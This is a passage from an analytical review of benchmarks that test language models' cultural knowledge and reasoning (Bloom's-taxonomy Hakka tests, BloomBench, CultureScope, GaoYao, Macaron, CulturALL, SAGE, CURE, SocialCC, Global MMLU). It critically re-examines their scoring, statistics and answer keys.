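| Level | Chang and colleagues, closed-book (4 models) | Chang and colleagues, open-book (Llama 3.1) | Lee and colleagues, closed-book (3 models) | Lee and colleagues, open-book (3 models) |
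|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 69.2% | 91.1% | 71.6% | 94.3% |
| Understand | 83.6% | 94.6% | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Apply | 78.9% | 91.1% | 80.6% | 91.0% |
| Analyse | 80.0% | 90.3% | 81.5% | 90.7% |
| Evaluate | 85.0% | 89.5% | 85.3% | 90.8% |
| Create | 84.3% | 84.7% | 83.6% | 85.8% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models are more accurate at lower levels, such as remembering and understanding, than at higher ones, such as evaluating and creating. The open-book results roughly fit this pattern, but in the closed-book results, remembering is by far the hardest level and evaluating is the easiest.

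Remembering was the weakest level for all seven models tested closed-book, and creating was the weakest in all four open-book tests. Each model answered 1,693 questions per level, so the margin of error on a single score is about two points.

### The analysis of variance

Lee and colleagues also used an analysis of variance to test whether accuracy depends on the level. This method calculates F, the ratio of the differences between groups to the remaining variation. They report F(6,30) = 2.26 for level, with a p-value of 0.065, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. They conclude that models perform fairly consistently across levels and that the choice of model matters more.

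The numbers in brackets show a mistake. The first should be one less than the number of levels, so six levels should give 5. A 6 means that the analysis had seven levels, and the extra one must be the "overall accuracy" row at the bottom of the paper's table. Repeating the calculation confirms this. The F for differences between models is 15.81 with the extra row, as published, and about 11.3 without it. For level, removing the row leaves F at 2.26 and raises the p-value to about 0.08, so the mistake makes little difference to the paper's conclusion about levels.

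A more serious problem is that the analysis combines closed-book and open-book scores, which follow opposite patterns. Without documents, models scored 12 points lower on remembering than on creating, but with documents they scored more than eight points higher. Averaging the two conditions makes remembering and creating look almost the same, at 82.9 and 84.7 per cent. Analysed separately, the closed-book scores give an F of about 20 and the open-book scores about 46, both with p-values below 0.001. These values are rough because each group has only three models, but level clearly matters in both conditions.

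The conclusion about the choice of model has a similar flaw, because the analysis treats each model with and without documents as two different models. The three models' overall scores range from 80.5 to 82.3 per cent without documents and from 90.5 to 92.5 per cent with them. Adding documents therefore raises the score by about ten points, while choosing a different model changes it by about two.

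Lee and colleagues also write that these results "validate the appropriateness of Bloom's framework" for evaluating language models. This conclusion is odd because the test found no significant difference between the levels. If the levels really made no difference to the scores, there would be little reason to report them separately.

### Why recall was hardest

The closed-book scores don't fit Bloom's assumption that learners master the levels in order. Llama 3.1 answered 1,043 remembering questions and 1,364 creating questions correctly, so it got the creating question right and the remembering question wrong for at least 321 entries. GPT-4o did the same for at least 258. Neither paper reports each model's results by entry, which would show the exact numbers.

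One explanation is that language models learn differently from people and can reason about a culture without having memorised its details. *Almieyar-Oryx-BloomBench* (Abootorabi, Ghahroodi and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from BLOOMQA, a benchmark for practical fields such as teaching and dietetics, on which models sometimes did better at analysis than at basic recall.

A simpler explanation is that the questions differ in how much knowledge of Hakka culture they require. A model that has never come across the settlements in Miaoli County can't work out their names. But a question about using Hakka clothing in modern fashion may have one option that adapts traditional patterns respectfully and three that are careless or irrelevant. A model could pick the right one just by recognizing a sensible answer.

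The effect of the documents supports the simpler explanation. In Lee and colleagues' tests, documents raised accuracy by about 23 points on remembering questions, nine or ten on understanding, applying and analysing, between five and six on evaluating, and only two on creating. If the creating questions required facts that the models lacked, supplying those facts should have helped more.

Lee and colleagues interpret the small gain differently, suggesting that models rely too heavily on the retrieved text and so become less original. In their error analysis, they report that even the best models recycled facts without offering new cultural perspectives, and that models without documents wrote more fluently. But their prompts told models to answer with letters only, and such answers can't show fluency or originality. These observations must come from another test, or from what Lee and colleagues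 expected to see.

Documents may also have helped so little because some of the answers are debatable. On the creating questions, all six combinations of model and condition scored between 82.8 and 86.0 per cent. If about a seventh of the questions have more than one defensible answer, more documents won't raise the scores much further. Lee and colleagues could check this by looking for questions on which all the models chose the same "wrong" option.

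Researchers could easily check how much the higher-level questions depend on knowledge of the Hakka. They could replace "Hakka" with another group's name, or show a model the four options without the question. If accuracy hardly fell, the questions would be testing something else. They could also give the test to people in Taiwan who know the culture well and to people who know nothing about it. Neither paper reports a human baseline.

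The open-book gains also call for some caution, because Chang and colleagues let Llama consult the same encyclopedia they had used to write the questions. It probably contained the answers to the recall questions, so the open-book recall score mainly tests the search program. That score would be useful to a museum that wants a chatbot to answer questions from its own archive, but it is weak evidence of what the model knows.

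The two conditions also differed in how much reasoning the models could do. Lee and colleagues allowed up to ten steps of reasoning in the open-book prompt but requested only the letters in the closed-book prompt, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning. Chang and colleagues also write that they gave every model some preliminary training on Hakka culture. If so, their closed-book scores probably overstate what the public versions of these models knew.

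Retrieved facts don't always help. *CultureScope* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) added up to three cultural facts to prompts about Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. Models did worse with a small number of facts than with none, and improved only when they had enough relevant ones. The Hakka results therefore show what retrieval can achieve when the collection closely matches the questions, but it often won't closely match a user's question.

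### Can choosing an answer measure creating?

Lee and colleagues turned creative tasks into multiple-choice questions by having experts decide in advance which answer was the most culturally appropriate and innovative. A model can therefore pick the best of four exhibition plans by judging them, which the taxonomy calls evaluating, without designing an exhibition itself.

Judging proposals is a useful skill, and a test could reasonably measure it if it labeled the skill as judging. Even then, the answer key would be difficult to defend, because which proposal is the most innovative is partly a matter of taste. One expert might prefer an exhibition that explains Hakka history to outsiders, and another might prefer one that gives space to young Hakka artists. Experts can agree fairly easily on which proposal contains a factual mistake.

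Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the format limits what models can express and may underestimate their creativity. The format could just as easily overestimate it, because recognising a good plan is usually easier than drawing one up, and a model that guesses at random will get a quarter of the questions right.

The wording of the options can also give the answer away. When a language model writes the options, the correct one may be longer or more balanced than the others. The theory-of-mind benchmark reduces this risk by requiring all the options to be similar in length and grammatical form. Neither Hakka paper mentions such a rule.

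The format also affects other levels. A student who compares Hakka opera with another form of theatre has to decide which features matter and how they differ, while a model given four comparisons only has to recognise the accurate one. If the encyclopedia contains that comparison, the model can recall it or look it up, which may be why documents helped with the analysis questions.

Lee and colleagues recommend that future tests let models write their own answers and have experts judge them for originality, coherence and cultural fit. This would test creating directly but take much more work. Their test has 1,693 creating questions, so experts who spent five minutes on each answer would need about 140 hours to grade a single model.

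### BloomBench

Abootorabi and colleagues applied all six of Bloom's levels to questions about images in BloomBench, a benchmark of 7,747 multiple-choice items in English and Arabic. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate the questions and the scenarios behind them, which are set in Western, Middle Eastern and North African contexts. The team found photographs on the web to match the scenarios. They reviewed 969 items with the help of a newer model and found errors in 15.

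BloomBench is only partly about culture. Its remembering questions test whether models can recognise things such as animals, colours, logos and traffic signs. Some of its evaluating questions are about cultural insensitivity, but others are about the technical quality of a photograph.

Abootorabi and colleagues report that models struggled with both factual recall and creative synthesis. How badly they did at recall depends on the scoring method. In the first method, the model names an option and the program checks the letter. In the second, the program ignores what the model writes and checks which option it considers most probable. The table gives the average scores in English:

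| Level | Model names an option (8 models) | Most probable option (7 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | 84% | 31% |
| Understand | 92% | 60% |
| Apply | 81% | 49% |
| Analyse | 87% | 59% |
| Evaluate | 88% | 55% |
| Create | 80% | 47% |

Remembering ranks fourth of the six levels with the first method, but with the second it is by far the weakest and not much better than guessing. Google's Gemma 3 27B got 86 per cent of the remembering questions right by naming an option, but only 14 per cent by probability. Guessing without knowing the answers would get about 25 per cent right, so something about the scoring method is probably pushing the model towards wrong options.

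Abootorabi and colleagues reject this explanation because the second method lowered some models' scores much more than others'. But a scoring method can suit some models better than others, particularly if developers have trained them to answer in different ways. The ArabCulture results were similar. One model scored 80 per cent by letter and 40 per cent by probability.

BloomBench only weakly supports the finding that models are bad at remembering cultural facts. Its recall questions are mostly about recognising what is in a picture, and models do reasonably well on them when they answer normally.

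The questions at the "creating" level are also multiple-choice. In one type, the model chooses the ending that best fits a poem's rhyme and storyline. Abootorabi and colleagues call this "discriminative creativity" and describe it as a prerequisite for producing something new. Their term is more accurate than "creating", but choosing a good last line is still very different from writing one.

Creating was the hardest level in BloomBench with the first method, but one of the easier ones in the closed-book Hakka tests. Both use four options, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers wrote the questions. BloomBench includes a "trap" among the wrong options, and a poem's ending has to satisfy several conditions at once. Scores for "creating" on different benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

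Switching from English to Arabic lowered the average score by about seven points for creating and about four for understanding. The team wrote the items in English and had a model translate them, so the gap may partly reflect the translations. A rhyme or a story may be harder to translate well than a question about what is happening in a photograph.

### Sorting topics or sorting thinking

Some benchmarks have "layers" or "levels" that sort questions by the part of a culture they cover instead of the thinking they require. The two are easy to confuse because both describe some questions as "deeper" than others. A question asking for the Chinese term for filial piety, the duty of children towards their parents, concerns a deeply held value but requires only recall. Working out when to book a train in China around the Spring Festival is an everyday matter, but it requires combining several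 facts.

CultureScope mainly sorts cultural knowledge by subject. Zhang and colleagues based it on the idea that a culture is like an iceberg, with visible customs above the surface and values below. They used three layers: institutional norms, behavioural patterns, and core values and social structures. These contain 140 narrower topics, such as festivals, measurement units and family dynamics. The team searched the web for these topics, had GPT-4o extract facts from the pages, and generated about 44,000 questions about Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures.

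Deeper topics were not necessarily harder. When asked in English, GPT-4o correctly answered 92 per cent of the questions about values and beliefs for both cultures, compared with 85 per cent for geography and customs. People have written a great deal about Chinese and Spanish family values, so a model can learn about them from text, as it does about festivals.

CultureScope also has four types of question that are closer to Bloom's levels. Factual questions ask what people do, and conceptual ones ask what a practice means. Misleading questions test whether a model detects a cultural bias, and multi-hop questions require it to combine several pieces of knowledge. Models did clearly worst on the misleading questions for Spanish-speaking cultures, but the difference was smaller and less consistent for Chinese culture. The difficulty of a question type can therefore depend on the culture, which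 a single ranking of mental operations would not predict.

*CultureVLM* (2025) sorts questions about images from more than 100 countries by the kind of thinking they require, but doesn't use Bloom's taxonomy. A model first has to recognise something, such as a dish, then answer a question about its cultural background, and finally reason about a scene containing it. These three steps are easier to tell apart than Bloom's six levels, and each is fairly clearly connected to the one before. For example, a model that can't identify the dish will probably fail a question about when people eat it.

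### GaoYao's "cognitive sub-layers"

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The GaoYao Benchmark*, combine both kinds of sorting. GaoYao has 182,300 items in 26 languages, most of them from existing benchmarks. Its three main layers sort content: general abilities that are the same in every language, concepts that cultures share but treat differently, and concepts that belong to one culture. A dragon, for example, is usually a monster in Western stories and a sign of good fortune in Chinese ones. Liu and colleagues then divide the layers into nine "cognitive sub-layers" and match these to Bloom's levels:

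| Bloom's levels | GaoYao's sub-layers |
|---|---|
| Remember and understand | Knowledge, reading, translation |
| Apply and analyse | Reasoning, mathematics |
| Evaluate and create | Instruction following, dialogue, cross-cultural questions, monocultural questions |

The sub-layers are types of task, and Liu and colleagues assign each type to a pair of levels rather than sorting the individual questions. But a mathematics problem can require a memorised formula or an original proof, and a translation can be routine or demand careful judgement.

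GaoYao places all the tasks in its two cultural layers at the top of Bloom's levels. Liu and colleagues argue that these tasks require models to weigh social nuances and choose between plausible answers, not just retrieve facts. This may be true of some items, but it describes SuperBLEnD poorly, which they built by extending BLEnD from 16 to 34 cultures. Its questions are still about everyday facts, such as what people drink in Malaysian nightclubs, and someone who knows the answer only has to remember it. Meanwhile, GaoYao places INCLUDE's exam questions on local history and law at the bottom level, as a test of knowledge.

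To make SuperBLEnD harder, Liu and colleagues had a language model rephrase the questions and add new wrong options. For the 16 original cultures, accuracy fell from 78.1 to 57.3 per cent for the small model Qwen3-8B, from 78.5 to 70.4 per cent for GPT-5, and from 72.6 to 68.1 per cent for the much larger Qwen3-235B. They take this as evidence that the new version tests cultural reasoning. But rephrasing was supposed to leave the cultural facts unchanged, so a model still needs the same knowledge and also has to cope with more complicated sentences. Qwen3-8B's drop of 20.8 points is larger than the 12-point gap between remembering and creating in the closed-book Hakka test, so wording and wrong options can affect scores more than the supposed level does.

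Liu and colleagues also compared how 23 models rank in each of the three main layers. The ranking for general abilities correlated at 0.74 with the cross-cultural ranking and at 0.61 with the monocultural one. They conclude that general skill transfers less well to deeper cultural knowledge. However, the monocultural questions come from CultureScope and cover only Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. Two Chinese models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, rose from ninth to first and from fifteenth to fourth, perhaps because they had learned more about China, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to eighth.

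One of GaoYao's findings does suggest that grouping tasks by mental operation can be informative. Letting large models reason at length before answering helped little with remembering and understanding, but considerably with evaluating and creating. That makes sense, because reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. But the evaluating and creating group mixes cultural questions with instruction following, and Liu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to models paying closer attention to users' instructions, so the result doesn't show that reasoning helps with culture.

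Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by switching reasoning on and off in Qwen3-8B. Reasoning raised the model's accuracy on Chinese culture from 83.8 to 89.3 per cent when the questions were in Chinese. Accuracy on Spanish-speaking cultures rose less, from 71.3 to 73.4 per cent in Spanish and from 82.7 to 83.4 per cent in English. They suspect that reasoning helps mainly when a model has already learned enough about the culture.

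A benchmark could pair each topic with each mental operation, as Ford's grid does for lessons and a two-way blueprint does for examinations. CultureScope has most of what this would require, but Zhang and colleagues report its scores separately by topic and by question type. A developer can see that models often get misleading questions about Spanish-speaking cultures wrong, but not whether the errors are about family, religion or food.

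## Can a test show that a model uses cultural knowledge well?

Several recent benchmarks test whether models can apply what they know about a culture. Their tasks vary from combining facts or solving a practical problem to comparing two cultures, explaining a judgement or holding a conversation. Researchers often find low scores and conclude that models know more than they can use. That is plausible, but low scores can also come from obscure facts, strict scoring rules or mistakes in the answer key, and most of these benchmarks can't rule out those causes.

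### Separating the topic from the reasoning

*Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues, 2026) comes close to pairing each topic with each mental operation. Each of its 100 fill-in-the-blank question templates has labels for the reasoning it requires (seven types, such as causal, temporal and mathematical) and the part of a culture it concerns (22 aspects, such as food, naming and funerals). Two native speakers from each of 20 countries filled in the blanks in English and translated the result into the local language. In CulturalBench, contributors chose what to write about, so one country could end up with harder kinds of question than another. Macaron largely avoids this, although one country's writers may still have picked more obscure facts.

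One template lists four gifts and asks how many would suit a friend's wedding. A writer from Morocco would make the friend Moroccan and choose the gifts accordingly. Each completed template becomes a multiple-choice question, a true statement and a false statement, all in two languages, so the 1,977 completed templates produce 11,862 questions. Three other native speakers answered each multiple-choice question, and on average all three chose the same option 91 per cent of the time.

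The best of the 21 models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on, scored 86.5 per cent overall. The models averaged 65.8 per cent on the true-or-false statements. When Elsetohy and colleagues gave a mark only if a model both accepted the true statement and rejected the matching false one, the average fell to 36.6 per cent.

Most of that fall is arithmetic. A model that judges 65.8 per cent of statements correctly, with independent errors, will get both statements in a pair right only about 43 per cent of the time. The last column of the table gives the result of this calculation, done separately for each model and then averaged:

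| Models | Single statements | Both statements right | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (4) | 78.4% | 62.1% | 62% |
| Commercial models and DeepSeek V3.1, without reasoning (7) | 71.7% | 48.4% | 52% |
| Other downloadable models (10) | 56.6% | 18.2% | 32% |
| All 21 | 65.8% | 36.6% | 44% |

About 21 of the 29 points come from requiring two right answers. The other eight come about because some models tend to give the same answer for both statements. A model that calls everything true gets half of the single statements right but none of the pairs. Random guessing would get 25 per cent of the pairs right, and the ten downloadable models in the third row did worse.

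Elsetohy and colleagues conclude that shallow response habits inflate ordinary true-or-false scores. This fairly describes the weaker models. For the four reasoning models, however, the stricter scoring rule accounts for the whole drop, so their paired scores are not evidence of such habits.

The results by type of reasoning are harder to interpret. Mathematical questions were the hardest type for 20 of the 21 models, and models averaged only 37.5 per cent on the template about wedding gifts. Elsetohy and colleagues attribute the difficulty to having to recall rare facts and calculate with them. But the wedding-gift question only requires counting to four, which is easy, and the model has to judge four gifts to get one mark. If it judges each gift correctly 78 per cent of the time, it will get all four right about 37 per cent of the time. The low score may therefore show only that the question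 requires four facts where others require one.

Some of the labels also rest on very few templates. Naming was the easiest aspect of culture, at 92.5 per cent. A single template about guessing a friend's birthplace from their surname has the same score, so the result for naming may come from that template alone.

Macaron is better at isolating problems with language because each question exists in both English and the local language. Three Gemini models with reasoning scored an average of 1.3 points lower on multiple-choice questions in the local language than in English, while the 12 downloadable models scored 6.8 points lower. Both versions tested the same facts, so these models must have had trouble reading the local language or recalling the facts in it. The gap was especially large in Amharic, Yoruba, Zulu and the Arabic dialects.

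### Practical tasks

Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built the *CulturALL* benchmark to test models on questions closer to what users need, such as help planning a trip or buying something online. It has 2,610 items in 14 languages and covers 51 countries and regions. One question, in Chinese, is about choosing flowers in late August. The model has to work out which festival falls then, recall its customs and the meanings of different flowers, and choose suitable ones.

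The writers had to leave out hints that would make the cultural knowledge unnecessary. Many items don't name the country, so the model has to work out which culture matters, whereas most recall tests specify it. GPT-4o compares each short answer with the answer key, a role known as a model judge. A model judge can be biased, but checking short answers against a key leaves fairly little room for bias.

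When the test was released, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored highest, at 44.48 per cent. Without search, it scored 37.9 per cent, about the same as GPT-5 (37.6) and Claude Opus 4 (36.7). These models all date from August 2025 or earlier, so today's models may do considerably better.

The low scores partly result from how Lin and colleagues chose the items. They first tried each draft item on three models. If at least two answered correctly, the writers looked for ways to make it harder. For example, they could replace Hong Kong with the MacLehose Trail, a hiking route there, or combine the entry rules for Hong Kong and Bangkok in one question. Finally, they removed every item that all 15 combinations of model and settings had answered correctly. So a score of 44 per cent on the remaining items doesn't mean that models fail more than half of ordinary practical tasks.

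Swapping a famous place for an obscure one also tests whether a model has rarer knowledge rather than whether it uses knowledge better. The results suggest that missing facts were part of the problem, since web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 6.6 points, though two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gained little or nothing from it. More reasoning raised Gemini's score by 5.2 points but made almost no difference to GPT-5's.

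Some of the remaining errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. CulturALL had 15 volunteers, two for Chinese and one for each of the other 13 languages. A second volunteer checked each item, but for a question in Khmer or Kazakh, that person presumably had to rely on the English translation. The volunteer for Japanese was Chinese and had studied the language for ten years but lived in Japan for only one. Japanese was also among the languages in which models did worst. CulturALL has no human baseline, so it is unclear whether Japanese people would have agreed with the key.

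Translating the questions into English lowered Gemini's score from 44.5 to 36.4 per cent. Lin and colleagues suspect that translation loses cultural nuance. It also removes a clue about which country is meant, since a question in Kazakh is probably about Kazakhstan. Adding the country's name to the translated questions would show how much of the drop comes from losing that clue.

### Comparing two cultures

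Macaron and CulturALL mostly test one culture at a time. SAGE, the benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?*, is more intercultural. It has 4,530 items in Chinese and Spanish, based on about 210 concepts in each language. Some concepts have a close equivalent in the other culture, while others have only a partial one or none. The Chinese word *guójiā* can correspond to the Spanish *nación* (nation) or *estado* (state). *Yuán*, roughly a fated bond between people, differs from *destino* (destiny).

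In one type of item, people exchange stories about festivals such as China's Mid-Autumn Festival and Mexico's Day of the Dead, and a symbol means different things to them. The model must choose a suitable reply. A low-risk option might ask what the symbol means to the other person. The misleading options assume it means the same everywhere, or equate it with something in the speaker's own culture. Most items are multiple-choice or true-or-false, and experts grade the short-answer items.

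SAGE's most useful feature is that it varies how much help models get: no hint, a one-sentence definition of the concept, or a full explanation of how the cultures differ.

| Model and language | No hint | Definition | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 41% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4o, Spanish | 40% | 75% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Chinese | 40% | 49% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Spanish | 25% | 35% | 62% |
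| Llama 3 8B, Chinese | 10% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B, Spanish | 13% | 32% | 31% |

The hints supply the relevant knowledge, so the improvement doesn't support the interpretation in *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* that models often have this knowledge but fail to retrieve and apply it. A student who has never heard of *yuán* would also do better after reading a definition. To show that GPT-4o already knew the concept, researchers would have to ask it for the definition separately.

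The hints are better evidence about reasoning. Errors that remain after a full explanation can't easily come from missing knowledge, so Llama 3 8B, a small model, must have had other problems. It may have reasoned badly, misread the question or failed to answer in the required format.

These figures may also be unreliable. Without hints, several models scored well below the roughly 26 per cent expected from guessing if every multiple-choice question had four options and one right answer. SAGE counts a missing reply as wrong, so some of these failures may have little to do with culture. The paper's text and tables also disagree in places, and it lists a model called "LLaMA2.5-7B", although Meta released no version between Llama 2 and Llama 3.

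*CCU-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides the comparison of cultures into steps. Its 3,029 questions are about symbols in China, Japan and Mexico. A model first has to understand a symbol within one culture, then match it with symbols in another, then recognise where the two cultures might clash. The 19 models tested averaged 57.8 per cent, and matching symbols was the hardest step. If the questions at each step concern the same symbols, the test can show where a model goes wrong. For example, a model that understands a Chinese symbol and a Mexican one but can't match them has a problem with the comparison.

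### Explaining a judgement

A model can give the right answer for the wrong reason, so *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) requires models to explain their answers. It borrows Clifford Geertz's idea of "thick description", which interprets an act as well as recording it.

CURE combines situations from three existing datasets, NormAd, CASA and CultureBank, with a new set called SpecNorm. SpecNorm has 3,766 items from 145 countries and covers particular ethnic, religious or regional groups, so it avoids treating a country as a single culture. But every item in CURE, including those in SpecNorm, still tests one culture at a time.

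A NormAd story such as the one about Sarah, who eats with her left hand in India, shows how the test works. In the ordinary version, the model only says whether her behaviour is acceptable. In the longer version, it also has to explain the relevant norm in two to four sentences. GPT-5 then judges whether the explanation contains every essential part of the rule in the answer key. The other datasets have different criteria:

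| Dataset | What the judge looks for | Range of scores across ten models |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd | All essential parts of the norm | 0.40–0.55 |
| SpecNorm | The norm of the particular group | 0.39–0.58 |
| CASA | The meaning of a cultural symbol | 0.54–0.79 |
| CultureBank | A clear link between the person, the situation and the norm | 0.30–0.81 |

Vo and Koyejo conclude that tests without explanations systematically overestimate cultural competence, but their results are more mixed. Models usually scored higher without explanations when every item counted equally, except on NormAd. But when every possible verdict counted equally, so that a rare "no" mattered as much as a common "yes", the average score was 0.74 with explanations and 0.67 without. Requiring explanations may have improved the models' reasoning.

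The low marks for the explanations are better evidence of a weakness, but they depend on strict criteria. An explanation of Sarah's mistake may fail because it leaves out part of the rule, even if it is neither wrong nor insensitive. On CultureBank, the prompt asks for guidance, but the judge checks for an explicit link to the person's background. A good adviser might not repeat what the user has just said about themselves, which may partly explain why Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored only 0.30 on this measure.

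Vo and Koyejo also argue that the four measures capture independent skills, because models rank differently on each. But each measure applies to a different dataset, so the rankings may differ because the datasets contain different situations. Grading the same explanations on all four measures would settle whether the skills are independent.

To check the judge, three people graded 400 of the responses. Their ratings had correlations of 0.72 to 0.81 with GPT-5's, but there were 78 cases of strong disagreement. In about a quarter of these, the length of an explanation affected the mark for coherence.

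### Holding a conversation

*SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) and *CultureConverse* (2026) both test models over several turns of conversation. *SocialCC* has 3,060 scenarios involving people from 60 countries. In each one, two characters, both played by language models, discuss something that affects a third person. One model is told about a relevant custom and tries to provoke a cultural mistake. The model being tested is given only the situation, the characters' backgrounds and a goal, and its instructions don't tell it to think about culture.

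In one scenario, it is 24 April, and three colleagues have to finish a project by the end of the month. Mary is Dutch, Jim is Thai and Sasha is Moroccan. The tested model plays Sasha, whose goal is to agree on a suitable working schedule. The model playing Jim knows that 27 April is King's Day, a Dutch national holiday, and that Dutch people value leisure time. The conversation then has three stages:

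1. Jim suggests working overtime from 25 to 28 April. A reply that points out Mary's holiday earns 1 for awareness. One model agreed to the plan and offered to spread the work over the 26th, 27th and 28th, which earned 0.
2. Jim hints that the 27th is a special day but doesn't say why. A reply that named King's Day earned 1 for knowledge, while a vague reply about having had a busy week earned 0.
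3. Jim proposes asking Mary to work on the holiday anyway. One model answered that people in the Netherlands value leisure time and suggested the 28th instead. It earned 1 for knowing the value and 3, the maximum, for behaviour. Another suggested that everyone stay available at weekends if necessary, and earned 0 for both.

GPT-4o acts as the judge. It reads the whole conversation, along with the custom and the value that the scenario is about, and gives each score separately. Four of the 14 models show how differently the scores can turn out:

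| Model | Notices the problem unprompted | States the custom | States the value | Behaviour (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 58% | 45% | 2.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 53% | 41% | 2.04 |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 61% | 31% | 1.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37% | 50% | 37% | 1.96 |

Wu and colleagues report a significant gap between what models know and what they can apply. GPT-4o showed this gap in one scenario, where it played a Japanese student choosing a present for a Japanese friend who had got into university. When the other character suggested lilies, it called this a great idea and proposed adding a card. It mentioned that lilies are associated with funerals only when asked whether they would suit someone from Japan, and then suggested cherry blossoms or a bonsai tree. The question implied a problem with lilies but didn't mention funerals, so the model must already have known about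 the association.

But five of the 14 models, including GPT-4.1, which had the highest behaviour score, noticed problems more often than they stated the custom behind them. In one conversation, Llama advised against taking chrysanthemums to a Dutch friend in hospital because they suggest death in Chinese culture. The advice was right, because chrysanthemums are also associated with mourning in the Netherlands, but the model gave a reason from the wrong culture.

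The behaviour scores are hard to use because Wu and colleagues define them in two conflicting ways. In the main text, a score of 1 means that the model pursued its goal but ignored other people's cultural expectations, and a 2 means that it respected them but didn't reach the goal. The instructions to the judge, GPT-4o, reverse these meanings. Between 42 and 67 per cent of each model's conversations earned a 1, so if GPT-4o followed its instructions, the models most often failed by not finishing the task, while respecting the relevant value, which would be nearly the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

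The choice of values is another problem. Wu and colleagues took statements from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, that more than 80 per cent of a country's respondents supported. Some of these are prejudices, such as not wanting homosexual neighbours or believing that immigration increases crime. A model has to act in line with the majority's view to earn full marks for behaviour, so it could lose marks for politely declining to go along with a prejudice.

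Role-playing adds another difficulty. A Moroccan programmer may well not know when King's Day is, so a model that plays Sasha realistically might miss the holiday too. This explanation doesn't apply to the lilies, because that character was Japanese. Evaluators could avoid the problem by having the model act as an assistant that helps a user plan the meeting or choose the present.

### Why a model might know something and not use it

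A model may do well on a recall test and badly on a test of use for at least four reasons. It may lack the particular facts the second test requires. It may have those facts but fail to identify culture as relevant, or identify it as relevant and then reason badly. Or the second test may be noisier, with more ways to lose a mark.

Comparing scores from two unrelated benchmarks can't distinguish between these. A model with 90 per cent on CulturalBench's easy questions and 40 per cent on CulturALL has faced different facts, languages and scoring rules. The comparison has to involve the same fact in different conditions, and each of the main benchmarks provides only part of this:

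| Benchmark | Cultures in one item | What the model produces | What the design can help to isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaron | One | An option or a verdict | Trouble with the local language, and a habit of giving the same verdict |
| CulturALL | Usually one | A short answer | Facts that the model can look up |
| SAGE | Two | An option or a short answer | Errors that remain when the model has the facts |
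| CCU-Bench | One or more | Answers in five formats | Trouble with matching symbols or recognising conflicts |
| CURE | One | A verdict and an explanation | Right verdicts with incomplete reasons |
| SocialCC | Two or more | A conversation | Facts that the model mentions only after a hint |

NormAd presents its stories with or without the rule, so it can separate missing knowledge from poor reasoning, as SAGE does. The Japanese email experiment with GPT-4.5 was closer to SocialCC, because it drew out a convention that the model already knew.

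A fuller test would put each fact through four versions. For the lilies, these could be:

| What the model gets | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| A direct question about what lilies can signify in Japan | It lacks the knowledge |
| The conversation about the present, plus the fact about funerals | It reasons badly, or goes along with the other speaker |
| The conversation, plus a general reminder to consider culture | It has the knowledge but doesn't connect it with the situation |
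| The conversation alone | It doesn't notice that culture matters, if it passed the other three |

The reminder in the third version has to be neutral. If it appears only when something is wrong, a model can learn to object whenever it sees the reminder. Some conversations should involve a harmless present, such as sunflowers, so that evaluators can also catch models that see taboos where there are none. Every scenario in SocialCC contains a potential conflict, so a model that objected to everything might do well on awareness.

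Noise is easier to measure, because evaluators can repeat each conversation to see how often the result changes and can estimate the effect of the judge's mistakes. In SocialCC, GPT-4o as judge agreed with human graders 88 per cent of the time on both awareness and knowledge of customs. If its mistakes were equally likely in either direction, they would have pulled both scores towards 50 per cent and made the gap between them look smaller. When GPT-4o was the model being tested, it scored 45 per cent for awareness and 61 per cent for knowledge, which would correspond to true rates of about 43 and 64 per cent. Random mistakes by the judge therefore can't explain why GPT-4o stated customs more often than it noticed problems, although a consistent bias could.

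People could also play the tested character, which would provide the human baseline that SocialCC lacks. People sometimes agree to a meeting and only later remember that it falls on a colleague's holiday. If Japanese students also failed to object to the lilies a third of the time, the same failure rate in a model would be comparable to ordinary human inattention.

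## How can scoring favour one culture over another?

To give a model an overall score, people have to choose the questions, translate them, grade the answers and combine the results. Any of these steps can raise the score for one culture and lower it for another, even if the model knows both equally well.

### Choosing and translating the questions

Many multilingual tests began as English ones. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) contains about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including American history and American law. Developers often use translations of it to show how well their models work in other languages. But a translated question about American law still tests knowledge of American law. A model that answers it correctly in Yoruba can evidently read Yoruba, but may know nothing about Nigerian law.

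*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such questions are. Two hundred annotators helped review 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and at least three people looked at each question. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of them thought answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect.

This was true of 792 questions, or 28 per cent. Among the questions tied to a single culture, 86.5 per cent were about Western culture, and most of those were about the United States. Among those tied to a single region, 84.9 per cent were about North America or Europe. Singh and colleagues sometimes write that 28 per cent of MMLU requires Western knowledge, but that figure includes questions about other parts of the world, so the Western share is probably just under a quarter.

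Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on the whole sample and on each part of it. On the culturally sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models per language changed rank, moving 7.3 places in total. On the remaining questions, 3.4 models changed rank and moved 3.7 places. They conclude that cultural sensitivity significantly affects rankings.

Some of this difference would have appeared anyway, because the two sets of questions differ in size. The remaining questions make up 72 per cent of the sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall ranking. The smaller, culturally sensitive set also gives less precise scores.

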